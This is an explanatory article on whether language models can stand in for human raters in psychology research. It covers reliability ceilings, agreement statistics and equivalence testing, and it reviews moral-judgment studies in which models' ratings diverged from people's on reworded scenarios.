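# Large language models as stand-ins for human ratings in psychology, and how to check them

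## Human ratings and the statistics used to compare them with a model's

Psychologists often study qualities that no instrument can measure directly, such as how wrong an act is, how familiar a word feels, or how much empathy a story arouses. Instead, they ask people for ratings. A participant reads an item and picks a point on a scale, say from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and the researcher treats that number as evidence about the underlying quality, called the construct. Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, especially when a study needs many people to judge each of thousands of items. Since chatbots became widely available in late 2022, some researchers have put the same questions to a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. To test whether its answers can stand in for human ones, researchers need to compare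 them with human ratings of the same items (the human benchmark), and the conclusion depends heavily on which statistic they use.

A rating is subjective in the sense that it has no answer key. One careful reader may give a metaphor a 5 for vividness and another a 6 without either being wrong. Some of that difference reflects lasting differences in taste or in how people use a scale, and some comes from attention, fatigue or the previous item. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) treats both human and model ratings as noisy indicators of something nobody observes. The human ratings are therefore not the truth, but they should correlate with the model's if both track the same construct.

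### Three jobs for a model

A model rater receives a word, a picture or a scenario and returns a number, as a human judge would. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) describe this use for word norms, the tables of average familiarity or concreteness ratings that language researchers rely on. They use the correlation between independent sets of human ratings as their benchmark, and they advise against publishing model-made norms that nobody has checked against human ratings.

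To label text by a rubric, the researcher writes down what counts as, say, harm in a patient's complaint, and the model sorts the complaints. Bunt, Goddard and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on three such tasks in *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, with 1,500 hand-labelled texts for each. They used a third of the texts to improve the prompt and kept the rest for a final test, so that a prompt that happened to suit the development texts could not inflate the result.

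The most ambitious use of a model is as a simulated respondent, which is given a description of a person and fills in a questionnaire as that person would. A data set of such answers is called a silicon sample. The goal is to reproduce how answers vary across a population, rather than the consensus about an item. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, note that sending one prompt many times resembles questioning the same participant repeatedly. When they gave a moral questionnaire to the older GPT-3.5 1,000 times, the variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than the variance among people.

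Using a model to rate items requires different evidence from using it to simulate respondents. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) classes annotation and similar work as using the model as a research tool, where the core requirement is agreement with human coders or an accepted standard. A human simulator has to match data from a defined population, and the questionnaire has to work the same way for the model and for people before their average scores can be compared. A model rater and a human panel judge the same items, so the researcher can pair their ratings. A simulated respondent usually has no matching human respondent, so the researcher can compare only whole groups of answers.

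### Why psychologists average several raters

Suppose each rating is the sum of a true value for the item and some noise particular to the rater: $y_{ij} = \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$ for item $i$ and rater $j$. Averaging $k$ independent raters leaves the true value alone and divides the variance of the noise by $k$. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, write the reliability of the average as

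$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k},$$

the share of the variance in the averaged ratings that comes from real differences between items. This is the one-way intraclass correlation, ICC(1,k). In the plainer words of *SCRIBE* (2026), the single-rater version is the correlation to expect between two individual raters, and the averaged version is the correlation to expect between the means of two separate groups of raters. The Spearman–Brown formula leads from one to the other:

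$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}.$$

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) analysed a set of ratings of summaries in which a single expert's ratings of coherence had a reliability of .559. For the average of three such experts' ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of $3 \times .559 / (1 + 2 \times .559) = .79$.

Averaging ratings discards information about how much people disagreed. A mean of 4 on a seven-point scale can result from everyone choosing 4, or from half choosing 1 and half choosing 7. This loss may not matter for a word norm, but it matters a great deal for a silicon sample.

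### The reliability ceiling

Noise in either set of ratings pulls their correlation toward zero. If $r_1$ is the reliability of the human ratings and $r_2$ that of the model's, classical test theory gives

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 \cdot r_2}.$$

Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the highest correlation to expect is $\sqrt{r_1 \cdot r_2}$, the reliability ceiling, though the correlation in a sample can exceed it by chance. For a predictor with no noise, $r_2 = 1$, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{r_1}$.

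Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives that last case without assuming that every item is equally noisy. Take the perfect predictor to be $\hat{Y}$, the expected average rating of each item. Whatever remains of the observed average $Y$ after subtracting $\hat{Y}$ is noise with mean zero for every item, so the covariance of $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$ is simply the variance of $\hat{Y}$, and

$$\text{Corr}(Y,\hat{Y}) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}{\text{Var}(Y)}}.$$

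To estimate the numerator, Cumlin computes the noise variance of each item's mean from the spread of that item's ratings, averages this over items and subtracts the result from $\text{Var}(Y)$. The method works even when items have different numbers of raters, and Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. In one example, a program that predicts how good recorded speech sounds correlated only .39 with listeners' ratings of clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was .70, so the low correlation was due partly to the program's errors and partly to noise in the human ratings.

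The ceiling on a model's correlation with human ratings depends heavily on the number of raters. For judgments of how safe street scenes look to pedestrians, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts the ceiling at .37 with one rating per image, .78 with ten and .87 with twenty. A correlation of .35 would therefore be close to the ceiling with one rating per image but far below it with twenty.

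The claim that a model "agrees with the average better than a person does" can also mislead, because one person's ratings may be unreliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings of language learners from 80 raters. The mean of their ratings has a reliability of about .98, while one trained rater has a reliability of .371. The expected correlation between one rater and the panel mean is therefore $\sqrt{.371 \times .98} = .60$, while a noise-free scorer could reach .99. A model that correlates at .75 with the panel mean would do much better than the typical rater but still leave much of the variation in that mean unexplained.

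There is less agreement on how to measure the model's own reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of image judgments, trains ten versions of each network and averages the correlations across the 45 pairs. Few psychologists can retrain a commercial language model. They can repeat a prompt at the least random setting, but the ratings will be nearly identical, and this doesn't show how much they would change if the prompt were worded differently. Comparing ratings from several differently worded prompts is a better test, and Simons and colleagues recommend averaging across such prompts anyway.

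### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

Reliability is how consistently a set of ratings measures something, and validity is whether that something is the construct the researcher wanted to measure. High reliability is no evidence of validity, and Narayanan gives an unusually clean example of this.

The data are 1,600 machine-written news summaries, each rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance by three experts and five crowdworkers who received the same instructions. Both panels were reliable (.79 and .83 for coherence). Averaged over the four qualities, ratings from a model in the open-weight Qwen2.5 family correlated .55 with the experts' and .04 with the crowd's. The experts' own average predicted the crowd's no better (.01 to .07), so the low correlation with the crowd was not the model's fault. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above .6 with those of the rest of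 the panel, which shows that the crowdworkers were not answering at random but were consistently rating something different from what the experts rated.

Narayanan cannot say why, because the panels differed in procedure as well as people. The experts had a second round in which they saw each other's scores. Both panels would still have passed as sound targets after a correction for noise. A psychologist's report that a model "correlates .55 with humans" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies which humans.

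### Five items, three models

A toy example helps show what each comparison statistic measures. Suppose five items have average human ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Model A rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which is always one point too high. Model B rates them 4, 1, 3, 5 and 2, which are the right numbers but mostly on the wrong items. Model C rates them 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, which keeps the right order but pulls the ratings toward 3, a fault known as compressed spread.

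The usual starting point is the Pearson correlation across items, or item-level correlation. With human ratings $h_i$ and model ratings $m_i$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(m_i - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \sum_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2}}.$$

The formula subtracts each rater's mean and divides by each rater's spread, so errors in level or spread don't affect the result. Models A and C both score a perfect 1, and Model B scores 0. Spearman's correlation is the same formula applied to ranks; without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. It allows for a curved relation, but it is also unaffected by errors in level. Both correlations also depend on the items. If a list runs from the obviously trivial to the obviously grave, any rater who can tell the extremes apart will get a high correlation.

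This problem occurs with real judges. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 configurations and found that all of them ordered workplace texts better than chance but missed the average level of the workers' ratings.

Level is what the gap between means measures: 1 for model A, 0 for B and C. To compare gaps across scales, psychologists divide by a standard deviation and call the result Cohen's d, but there is more than one standard deviation to choose from. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, keeps the versions apart with subscripts. With the pooled standard deviation of two groups,

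$$d_s = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}.$$

For paired ratings the denominator can instead be the standard deviation of the differences:

$$d_z = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s_D}, \qquad s_D = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}.$$

Because $s_D$ depends on the correlation $r$, $d_z$ can give odd results for model raters. Suppose a model's ratings average 0.3 points too high and both standard deviations are 1.5. Then $d_s$ is 0.20 whatever the correlation, but $d_z$ is 0.20 when $r = .5$ and 0.63 when $r = .95$. The model that follows the human order more closely therefore appears to have the larger bias. For model A, the differences never vary, so $s_D$ is zero and $d_z$ has no finite value. A reported "d" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the denominator.

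To catch compressed spread a researcher has to look at the whole distribution. The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance is the average distance that ratings must travel along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of ratings, sort each set from low to high and average the gaps:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |h_{(i)} - m_{(i)}|.$$

(With unequal numbers, $W$ is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.) Model A has a distance of 1. Model C's sorted gaps are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.6. The distance can never be smaller than the gap between means, because the gap between means is the average of the same sorted differences with their signs left on, and positive and negative differences then cancel:

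$$|\bar{h} - \bar{m}| = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_{(i)} - m_{(i)})\right| \le W.$$

Model A's differences from the human ratings all point the same way, so the difference in means equals the distance. Model C's differences cancel completely when the means are compared, but the distance counts all of them. Because sorting discards which rating belongs to which item, model B has a distance of exactly 0 even though its ratings miss by 1.6 points on average. This doesn't matter for a silicon sample, where no pairing exists, but it makes the distance inadequate for judging a model rater unless a correlation is reported with it.

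### Coefficients of agreement

Several older coefficients try to capture order, level and spread in one number. Weighted kappa comes from the study of two people sorting cases into categories:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}.$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that the human put in category $i$ and the model in category $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two chose independently, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that mismatch, often the squared distance $(i-j)^2$. If every mismatch has a penalty of 1, weighted kappa becomes ordinary kappa, which suits labels without an order. The correction for chance matters most when one label dominates. If 95 of 100 complaints report no harm, a model that always answers "no harm" agrees with the human coder on 95% of them but has a kappa of 0.

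Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose a distance measure that suits categories, ranks or numbers.

The intraclass correlation returns here in a two-way form. An analysis of variance splits the ratings into variation between items, between raters, and a remainder, with mean squares $MS_I$, $MS_R$ and $MS_E$. For $n$ items and $k$ raters,

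$$ICC_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_E},$$

$$ICC_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_R - MS_E)}.$$

Only the agreement version of the intraclass correlation includes a term for differences in raters' average scores. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats a consistency value higher than the agreement value as a sign of systematic bias. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares people with models by computing the agreement version on two columns, the mean human score and the mean model score.

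| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap between means | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model's standard deviation ÷ human | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's d, pooled | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average miss per item | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | 0 | .80 |
| ICC, agreement | .83 | 0 | .83 |
| Weighted kappa, squared penalty | .80 | 0 | .80 |
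| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | .80 | .10 | .82 |

Model B ranks at or near the bottom on every agreement coefficient, but not on the means or the Wasserstein distance. Models A and C have the same agreement ICC and the same kappa, although one has a constant offset and the other has lost half of the spread. A few human ratings are enough to correct the offset, but a simulated population with half the human spread misrepresents how much people differ. Reporting the correlation, the difference between means and the ratio of standard deviations together is more informative than reporting any single coefficient in the table.

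### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Many researchers reach for a t-test instead. The unpaired test, in Welch's version, which does not assume equal variances, divides the gap between means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

The paired test divides the mean difference by its standard error, $t = \bar{D}/(s_D/\sqrt{n})$. It is used for paired ratings of the same items, while the unpaired test is used for separate groups of people and simulated respondents. In both tests, the p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true mean difference were zero.

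Model A is wrong by a full point on every item, but the unpaired test finds no significant difference: the standard error is 1.0, so $t = 1.0$ and $p = .35$. The paired test on the same ten numbers divides by zero because the error is the same on every item. Model B's ratings are unrelated to the human ones, yet both tests give $t = 0$ and $p = 1$, the highest possible p-value. So a non-significant result can mean that there were too few items to detect a real gap, or that the means match while the ratings of individual items do not.

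Repeating model A's pattern over 50 items raises the unpaired $t$ to 3.5 and lowers $p$ below .001, although the model is exactly as wrong as before. A large enough sample also makes trivial gaps significant. With standard deviations of 1.5, a gap of 0.05 points gives $t = 0.24$ with 100 ratings on each side and $t = 2.36$, $p = .02$, with 10,000. Most studies avoid this problem because human participants are expensive, but model ratings cost so little that a researcher can easily collect enough to reach significance. If those ratings are repeated answers about the same few items, they are also not independent observations. Lin lists this problem, called pseudoreplication, as a common failure.

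The misreading is old and widespread. Murphy, Merz and colleagues coded 599 articles from ten journals for *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (2025). They estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant result treat it as showing no effect. A similar mistake occurs in measurement research. Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues reviewed 42 reliability studies of medical instruments in *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability* (2013) and found that comparing means was the second most popular method, after the intraclass correlation.

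### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin $\Delta$, the smallest gap that would matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the standard procedure, two one-sided tests:

$$t_L = \frac{(M_1 - M_2) + \Delta}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{(M_1 - M_2) - \Delta}{SE}.$$

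If $t_L$ is large enough and $t_U$ is negative enough for each to be significant at the 5% level, we can reject gaps beyond the margin in either direction. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies wholly between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

Lakens works through a replication of a study on organic food and moral judgment. The two groups, of 95 and 89 people, averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, and the equivalence margin was 0.384 points. That gives $t_L = 3.14$ and $t_U = -2.69$, and the larger of the two p-values is .004. The replicators could therefore conclude that any effect was probably smaller than 0.384 points, which their non-significant t-test had not entitled them to do. A difference can also be both significant and equivalent, like the earlier difference of a twentieth of a point with 10,000 ratings.

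Small samples rightly make it hard to establish equivalence with this test. With five items and a margin of half a point, it cannot establish equivalent means for either model B or model C. Narrower margins require larger samples. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero, Lakens gives 70 people per group for a margin of $d = 0.5$ and 1,713 for $d = 0.1$.

The hard part is choosing the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, accept that there is no universal rule and ask authors to state and defend their choice. For model raters, one attractive option is to base the margin on how much people disagree with each other. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one human annotator at a time with a model, recomputes Krippendorff's alpha, and sets the margin at a fraction of the difference in alpha between groups of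 human annotators. The test can also apply to a study's result instead of its raw ratings, as in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), where the difference to bound is between the effect size from the model's answers and the one from people's.

An equivalence test supports a conclusion only about the quantity tested. If model B's pattern is extended to 500 items, its mean easily passes a test with a half-point margin, with $t$ values of about 5.6 in each direction, but its correlation with the human ratings is still 0.

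### Many tests at once

Comparisons between models and people usually involve several tests. With twenty questionnaire items tested separately, the chance of at least one $p < .05$ would be 64% if every true gap were zero and the tests were independent. Adjusted p-values take the number of tests into account. Bonferroni's method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests $m$. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on, raising any adjusted value that would fall below the one before it. Both methods hold the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, and Holm's always finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni's. The Benjamini-Hochberg false-discovery method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It multiplies the p-value of rank $i$ by $m/i$, then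 works down from the largest p-value, lowering any adjusted value that exceeds the one for the next-larger p-value.

With a Bonferroni correction, four p-values of .004, .015, .03 and .04 become .016, .06, .12 and .16, which leaves one difference significant at the .05 level. Holm's correction gives .016, .045, .06 and .06, which leaves two. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction gives .016, .03, .04 and .04, so all four remain significant.

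Corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni, reduce the risk of reporting differences that do not exist. But they favor a researcher who hopes to find no difference between a model and people, because they raise the p-values and so make the model look more human. The number of "items with no significant difference after Bonferroni correction" grows with the number of items in the questionnaire and shrinks with the number of participants, even if the model's ratings stay the same.

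## Moral scenarios: a correlation of .95 and a test by rewording

Much of the argument over replacing human raters with language models goes back to a correlation reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023). Dillion, Tandon and colleagues took 464 short descriptions of behaviour from five published papers. The acts ranged from shouting at a waiter to rescuing a person from an oncoming car, and people had already rated how moral each one was. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated the same acts from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and its ratings correlated .95 with the human averages.

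Before the test, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 sixteen other scenarios with their human ratings, as examples of how people use the scale. Those sixteen do not count toward the .95. The researchers also ran leakage checks to make sure the model had not memorised the scenarios, since contamination (test items or their human ratings in the training data) would make the result worthless. Within one of the five sources, they split the human raters by gender and by age, and the correlation stayed above .93 in every group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if men and women largely agree on which acts are bad, anything that predicts the men's averages will also predict the women's.

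GPT-3.5 and the human raters disagreed on some acts that pit one value against another. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral scenarios may suit a language model unusually well because the judgments depend so much on features the text states outright, such as intent, damage and a vulnerable victim.

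They called their finding "just one anecdote" and advised psychologists to let model data shift their beliefs only slightly. In their view, a model is most useful for trying out ideas, piloting items and backing up existing human results. Its answers best match those of Western English speakers, and it tends to reduce a range of opinions to the most common one.

### How a mix of good and bad acts raises the correlation

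The correlation between a model's ratings and people's can be high across very good and very bad acts even if the model's ratings don't show which of two bad acts is worse. Suppose people rate four bad acts −3.5, −3, −2.5 and −2, and four good acts 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. A model rates the same bad acts −3, −2, −3.5 and −2.5, and the good ones 2.5, 3.5, 2 and 3. The correlation is exactly 0 among the bad acts and exactly 0 among the good acts, but .96 across all eight.

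For two equally large groups centred at $c$ and $-c$, where people and model have the same variance $s^2$ within each group and correlate $r_w$ there, the overall correlation is

$$r = \frac{c^2 + r_w s^2}{c^2 + s^2}.$$

Here $c$ is 2.75 and $s^2$ is 0.3125, so the difference between the groups affects the correlation far more than the differences within them. A rater who gave −4 to anything bad and 4 to anything good would get an even higher correlation, .98.

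Real items can behave similarly. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new human ratings for 30 of the scenarios and printed the average for each in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. The averages range from 2.40 to 3.40 for the 16 good acts and from −3.49 to −1.96 for the 14 bad ones, with none in between. The two-answer rater would correlate .99 with these averages, as did GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Calculated from the printed averages, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people is −.09 among the good acts and .56 among the bad ones. Both figures are rough because there are so few items, but they show that little of the .99 comes from telling one good act from another. The full set of 464 scenarios varied more in intensity, so the gap between good and bad acts probably contributes less to the .95.

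Other statistics reveal the problem. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises work led by Matthew Grizzard, who compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were again very high. Yet the models' ratings differed clearly from the human average in 52 of the 60 situations, mostly because the models rated good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. The human averages took 57 different values, while one model used nine and the other 16, so the models often gave the same score to acts that people rated differently.

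### Thirty sentences with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the models' ratings would still agree with people's after the scenarios changed in meaning. They reasoned that because a model learns from strings of words, there is good reason to expect sensible output for strings that resemble its training text, but much less reason when a familiar string now means something else. So they edited each of the 30 scenarios as lightly as they could, sometimes by a single letter. They expected the edits to change people's ratings but leave the models' mostly the same.

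They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded versions, after a warning that some of the behaviour might seem bizarre and that this was not a mistake. Four models got the same instructions plus a few rated examples, and answered each query ten times. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 (the 70-billion-parameter version) and Centaur, a copy of that Llama model trained further on people's responses in psychology experiments.

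Two of the thirty pairs show the pattern:

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

After rewording, the average human rating changed sign for eight of the thirty acts and landed on exactly 0 for a ninth. GPT-4o-mini's rating didn't change sign once. The other models moved more, though still much less than people did:

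| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people, original wording | – | .97 | .99 | .99 | .99 |
| Correlation with people, reworded | – | .46 | .53 | .64 | .61 |
| Correlation of own ratings, original with reworded | .54 | .89 | .99 | .80 | .83 |
| Average shift in points | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

The range effect explains only a small part of the drop in the second row. Rewording pulled the human averages toward the middle of the scale, reducing their standard deviation from 2.94 to 1.29. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the errors stay the same size. But if GPT-4o-mini's ratings had predicted the reworded acts as accurately as the originals, the correlation would have fallen from .99 to about .95, not to .53. The model's mean squared error, which does not depend on the range, rose from 1.0 to 9.1,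 so a typical error grew from one point to three on a nine-point scale.

For the two models closest to people, Schröder and colleagues added a regression comparison. They plotted each act's reworded rating against its original rating, and asked whether one straight line could serve both people and the model. Chow's test answers this by comparing the squared errors around a single pooled line, $S_p$, with the squared errors around separate lines for people and model, $S_1$ and $S_2$:

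$$F = \frac{(S_p - S_1 - S_2)/2}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n_1 + n_2 - 4)}.$$

With 30 acts on each side, $F$ was 5.47 for Llama ($p = .007$) and 6.36 for Centaur ($p = .003$), so in both cases separate lines for people and the model fit better than one shared line. Extreme scoring alone would not produce this result, because a model that multiplied every human rating by 1.3 would have a line with the same slope as people's.

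Another test gives weaker evidence against these two models. Llama's ratings of the two versions correlated .80, against .54 for people. A Bonferroni correction raised the p-value for that difference from .035 to .277, and the p-value for Centaur's difference from people from .015 to .119. Thirty items are too few to say much about differences of this size, and neither result is evidence that the models reacted as people did.

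### Was the rewording a fair test?

Some of the new sentences are very odd. One person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, another closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and a third offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. A reader could easily assume the kitten sentence was a mistake and rate the rescue the writer must have meant. GPT-4o-mini's rating of 3.61 would then be sensible, although people rated the sentence 0.80.

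In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised this objection and tested it. They asked people how confusing each sentence was. The reworded items from the earlier study had an average confusion rating of 2.70, against 1.45 for the originals, and people also disagreed more about how moral the acts were on the reworded items. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, missed the human average by 1.08 points more on the reworded items than on the originals. Controlling for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, and controlling for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

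That last result does not show that the gap has gone, because its 95% confidence interval, −0.21 to 1.08, includes both zero and the full size of the original gap. Dillion and colleagues point out that disagreement may be a sign of a hard moral question as well as a noisy average, and a model that fails on hard questions has a real weakness.

Their suggestion that the human averages were unstable also fits poorly with the earlier study's numbers. The standard deviation of people's individual ratings did rise, from 1.58 on average to 2.23. But if the 374 people split about evenly, roughly 187 rated each version, and averaging that many ratings removes nearly all the noise. The reliability ceiling for the reworded items is about .99. Confusion can still matter, since an average near zero may combine two readings of the same sentence. But it cannot explain the model's errors on sentences that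 nobody would misread, such as the one about rightfully convicted prisoners. People rated another reworded act, paying off one's debts before buying food for one's children, at −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.81.

The more persuasive part of the reply is a new experiment. Dillion and colleagues rewrote 72 of the original scenarios, changing how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the act was intentional. The human ratings came from 727 people, matched to the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. On the originals, all four models' ratings correlated .97 or .98 with people's. On the new versions, the correlations were .89 for GPT-3.5, .94 for GPT-4o-mini, and .95 for both GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. The average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new versions, and the confidence interval, −0.04 to 0.20, is narrow enough to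 rule out a large gap.

GPT-4o-mini was tested in both studies, so the earlier failure can't be put down simply to old or small models. Its mean squared error on reworded items was 9.1 in the first study and 1.43 in the second. The prompts and raters differed somewhat, but the choice of sentences is the most likely reason for such a large difference. The second study's sentences were clearer, and they weren't designed to reverse the verdict while keeping the wording almost identical. If most of the new versions left a bad act bad, a model could have given both versions the same rating with little added error. A stricter test would use clear sentences, make tiny edits that reverse people's judgments, and check whether the model's ratings change too.

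Newer models may well pass such a test. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the latest model in any of these comparisons, and it was already good at one relevant task, estimating how confusing people would find each sentence. Its estimates correlated .81 with people's own ratings, against .31 for GPT-3.5. A researcher could use them to remove unclear items before paying anyone to rate them. But even GPT-5's moral ratings had a mean squared error of 1.00 across the 144 scenarios, which means they were typically off by about a point. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points on average.

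A psychologist with a new set of scenarios can't assume the .95 correlation will hold. One model's correlation with people was .53 on one set of reworded acts and .94 on another, and a researcher couldn't have known from the model alone which to expect.

### Predicting answers or simulating a mind

The title of the 2025 paper claims that language models do not simulate human psychology, which is broader than what its data show. Someone could accept every number above and still ask what "simulate" adds to "predict". A model predicts human ratings if its ratings are close to the average human rating. To simulate human psychology in the strong sense, it must also reach those ratings by a process similar enough to the human one that studying the model tells us something about people.

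The fullest case against confusing the two comes from Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, which names the 2023 moral-judgment paper among its targets. Lin lists six fallacies:

1. *Equating token prediction with human intelligence.* A model learns which pieces of text tend to follow which. People's use of language also rests on bodies, senses and things they want to achieve.
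2. *Treating the model as the average human.* Developers train models to be accurate and helpful, and to beat people where they can. GPT-4 outdid people at detecting irony and did worse than they did at spotting a faux pas. Neither is what an average person would do.
3. *Reading alignment as explanation.* A digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time by different means. If a model worked as people do, its answers would correlate with theirs, but the correlation doesn't show that it works that way.
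4. *Anthropomorphizing.* Lin objects to the phrase "machine minds", and to the 2023 paper's statement that a model can act as only a single participant. The same model gives very different answers when the prompt gives it a different role.
5. *Essentializing identities.* A prompt to answer as "a Black woman" treats the label as if it fixed a set of opinions.
6. *Substituting model data for human evidence.* Until someone collects human data, nobody knows whether the model's answers match the people of interest. Once someone has, the model's answers are no longer needed.

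In the final version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, Lin distinguishes functional equivalence (the same outputs) from mechanistic equivalence (the same processes). Lin accepts models as tools for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses if researchers validate the outputs against human data. Lin calls this modest use "simulation", but Schröder and colleagues use that word for the claim they reject.

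The points about token prediction, explanation and anthropomorphism are good reasons not to treat a model as a small human mind, but they don't rule out using one when a psychologist only wants average ratings for 500 vignettes. The best defense of that use comes from the philosophy of science. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes reliabilism, the position that we can trust a computer simulation because of its track record even if nobody can follow its inner steps. A reliabilist can also answer the point about substitution, because human ratings of some items can show how far to trust the model on the rest. Researchers have since taken a similar approach by adding model answers to human decisions in moral dilemmas. Flórez Sánchez is more cautious than the reliabilist and concludes that language models are exploratory tools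 that should be used alongside other methods.

This reply seems right, but a track record covers only the kinds of items and answers that somebody has checked. The rewording study shows how easily a track record can fail to carry over to new items. As for answers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they mostly test whether the model's judgments match people's on carefully chosen scenarios.

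A study of whistleblowing shows that similar moral judgments can hide differences between models and people. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models' ratings of a physician with published human ratings. The physician either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. Across these four versions, the models' average ratings of moral character correlated .90 to .95 with those of one human sample. A correlation across only four averages is weak evidence, and one small Llama model reached .92 even though it rated silence and going to the press almost identically (4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale).

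The models' ratings of motives were further from people's. People rated a physician who spoke up as no keener to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 points), but every model rated the whistleblower as keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the whistleblower as more hostile, by 0.66 points, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or in no consistent direction. Wu and Dreher note that rescaling the models' ratings would not remove these differences. The models would have given a psychologist roughly the right answer about which act people admire most, but a misleading one about why people distrust whistleblowers.

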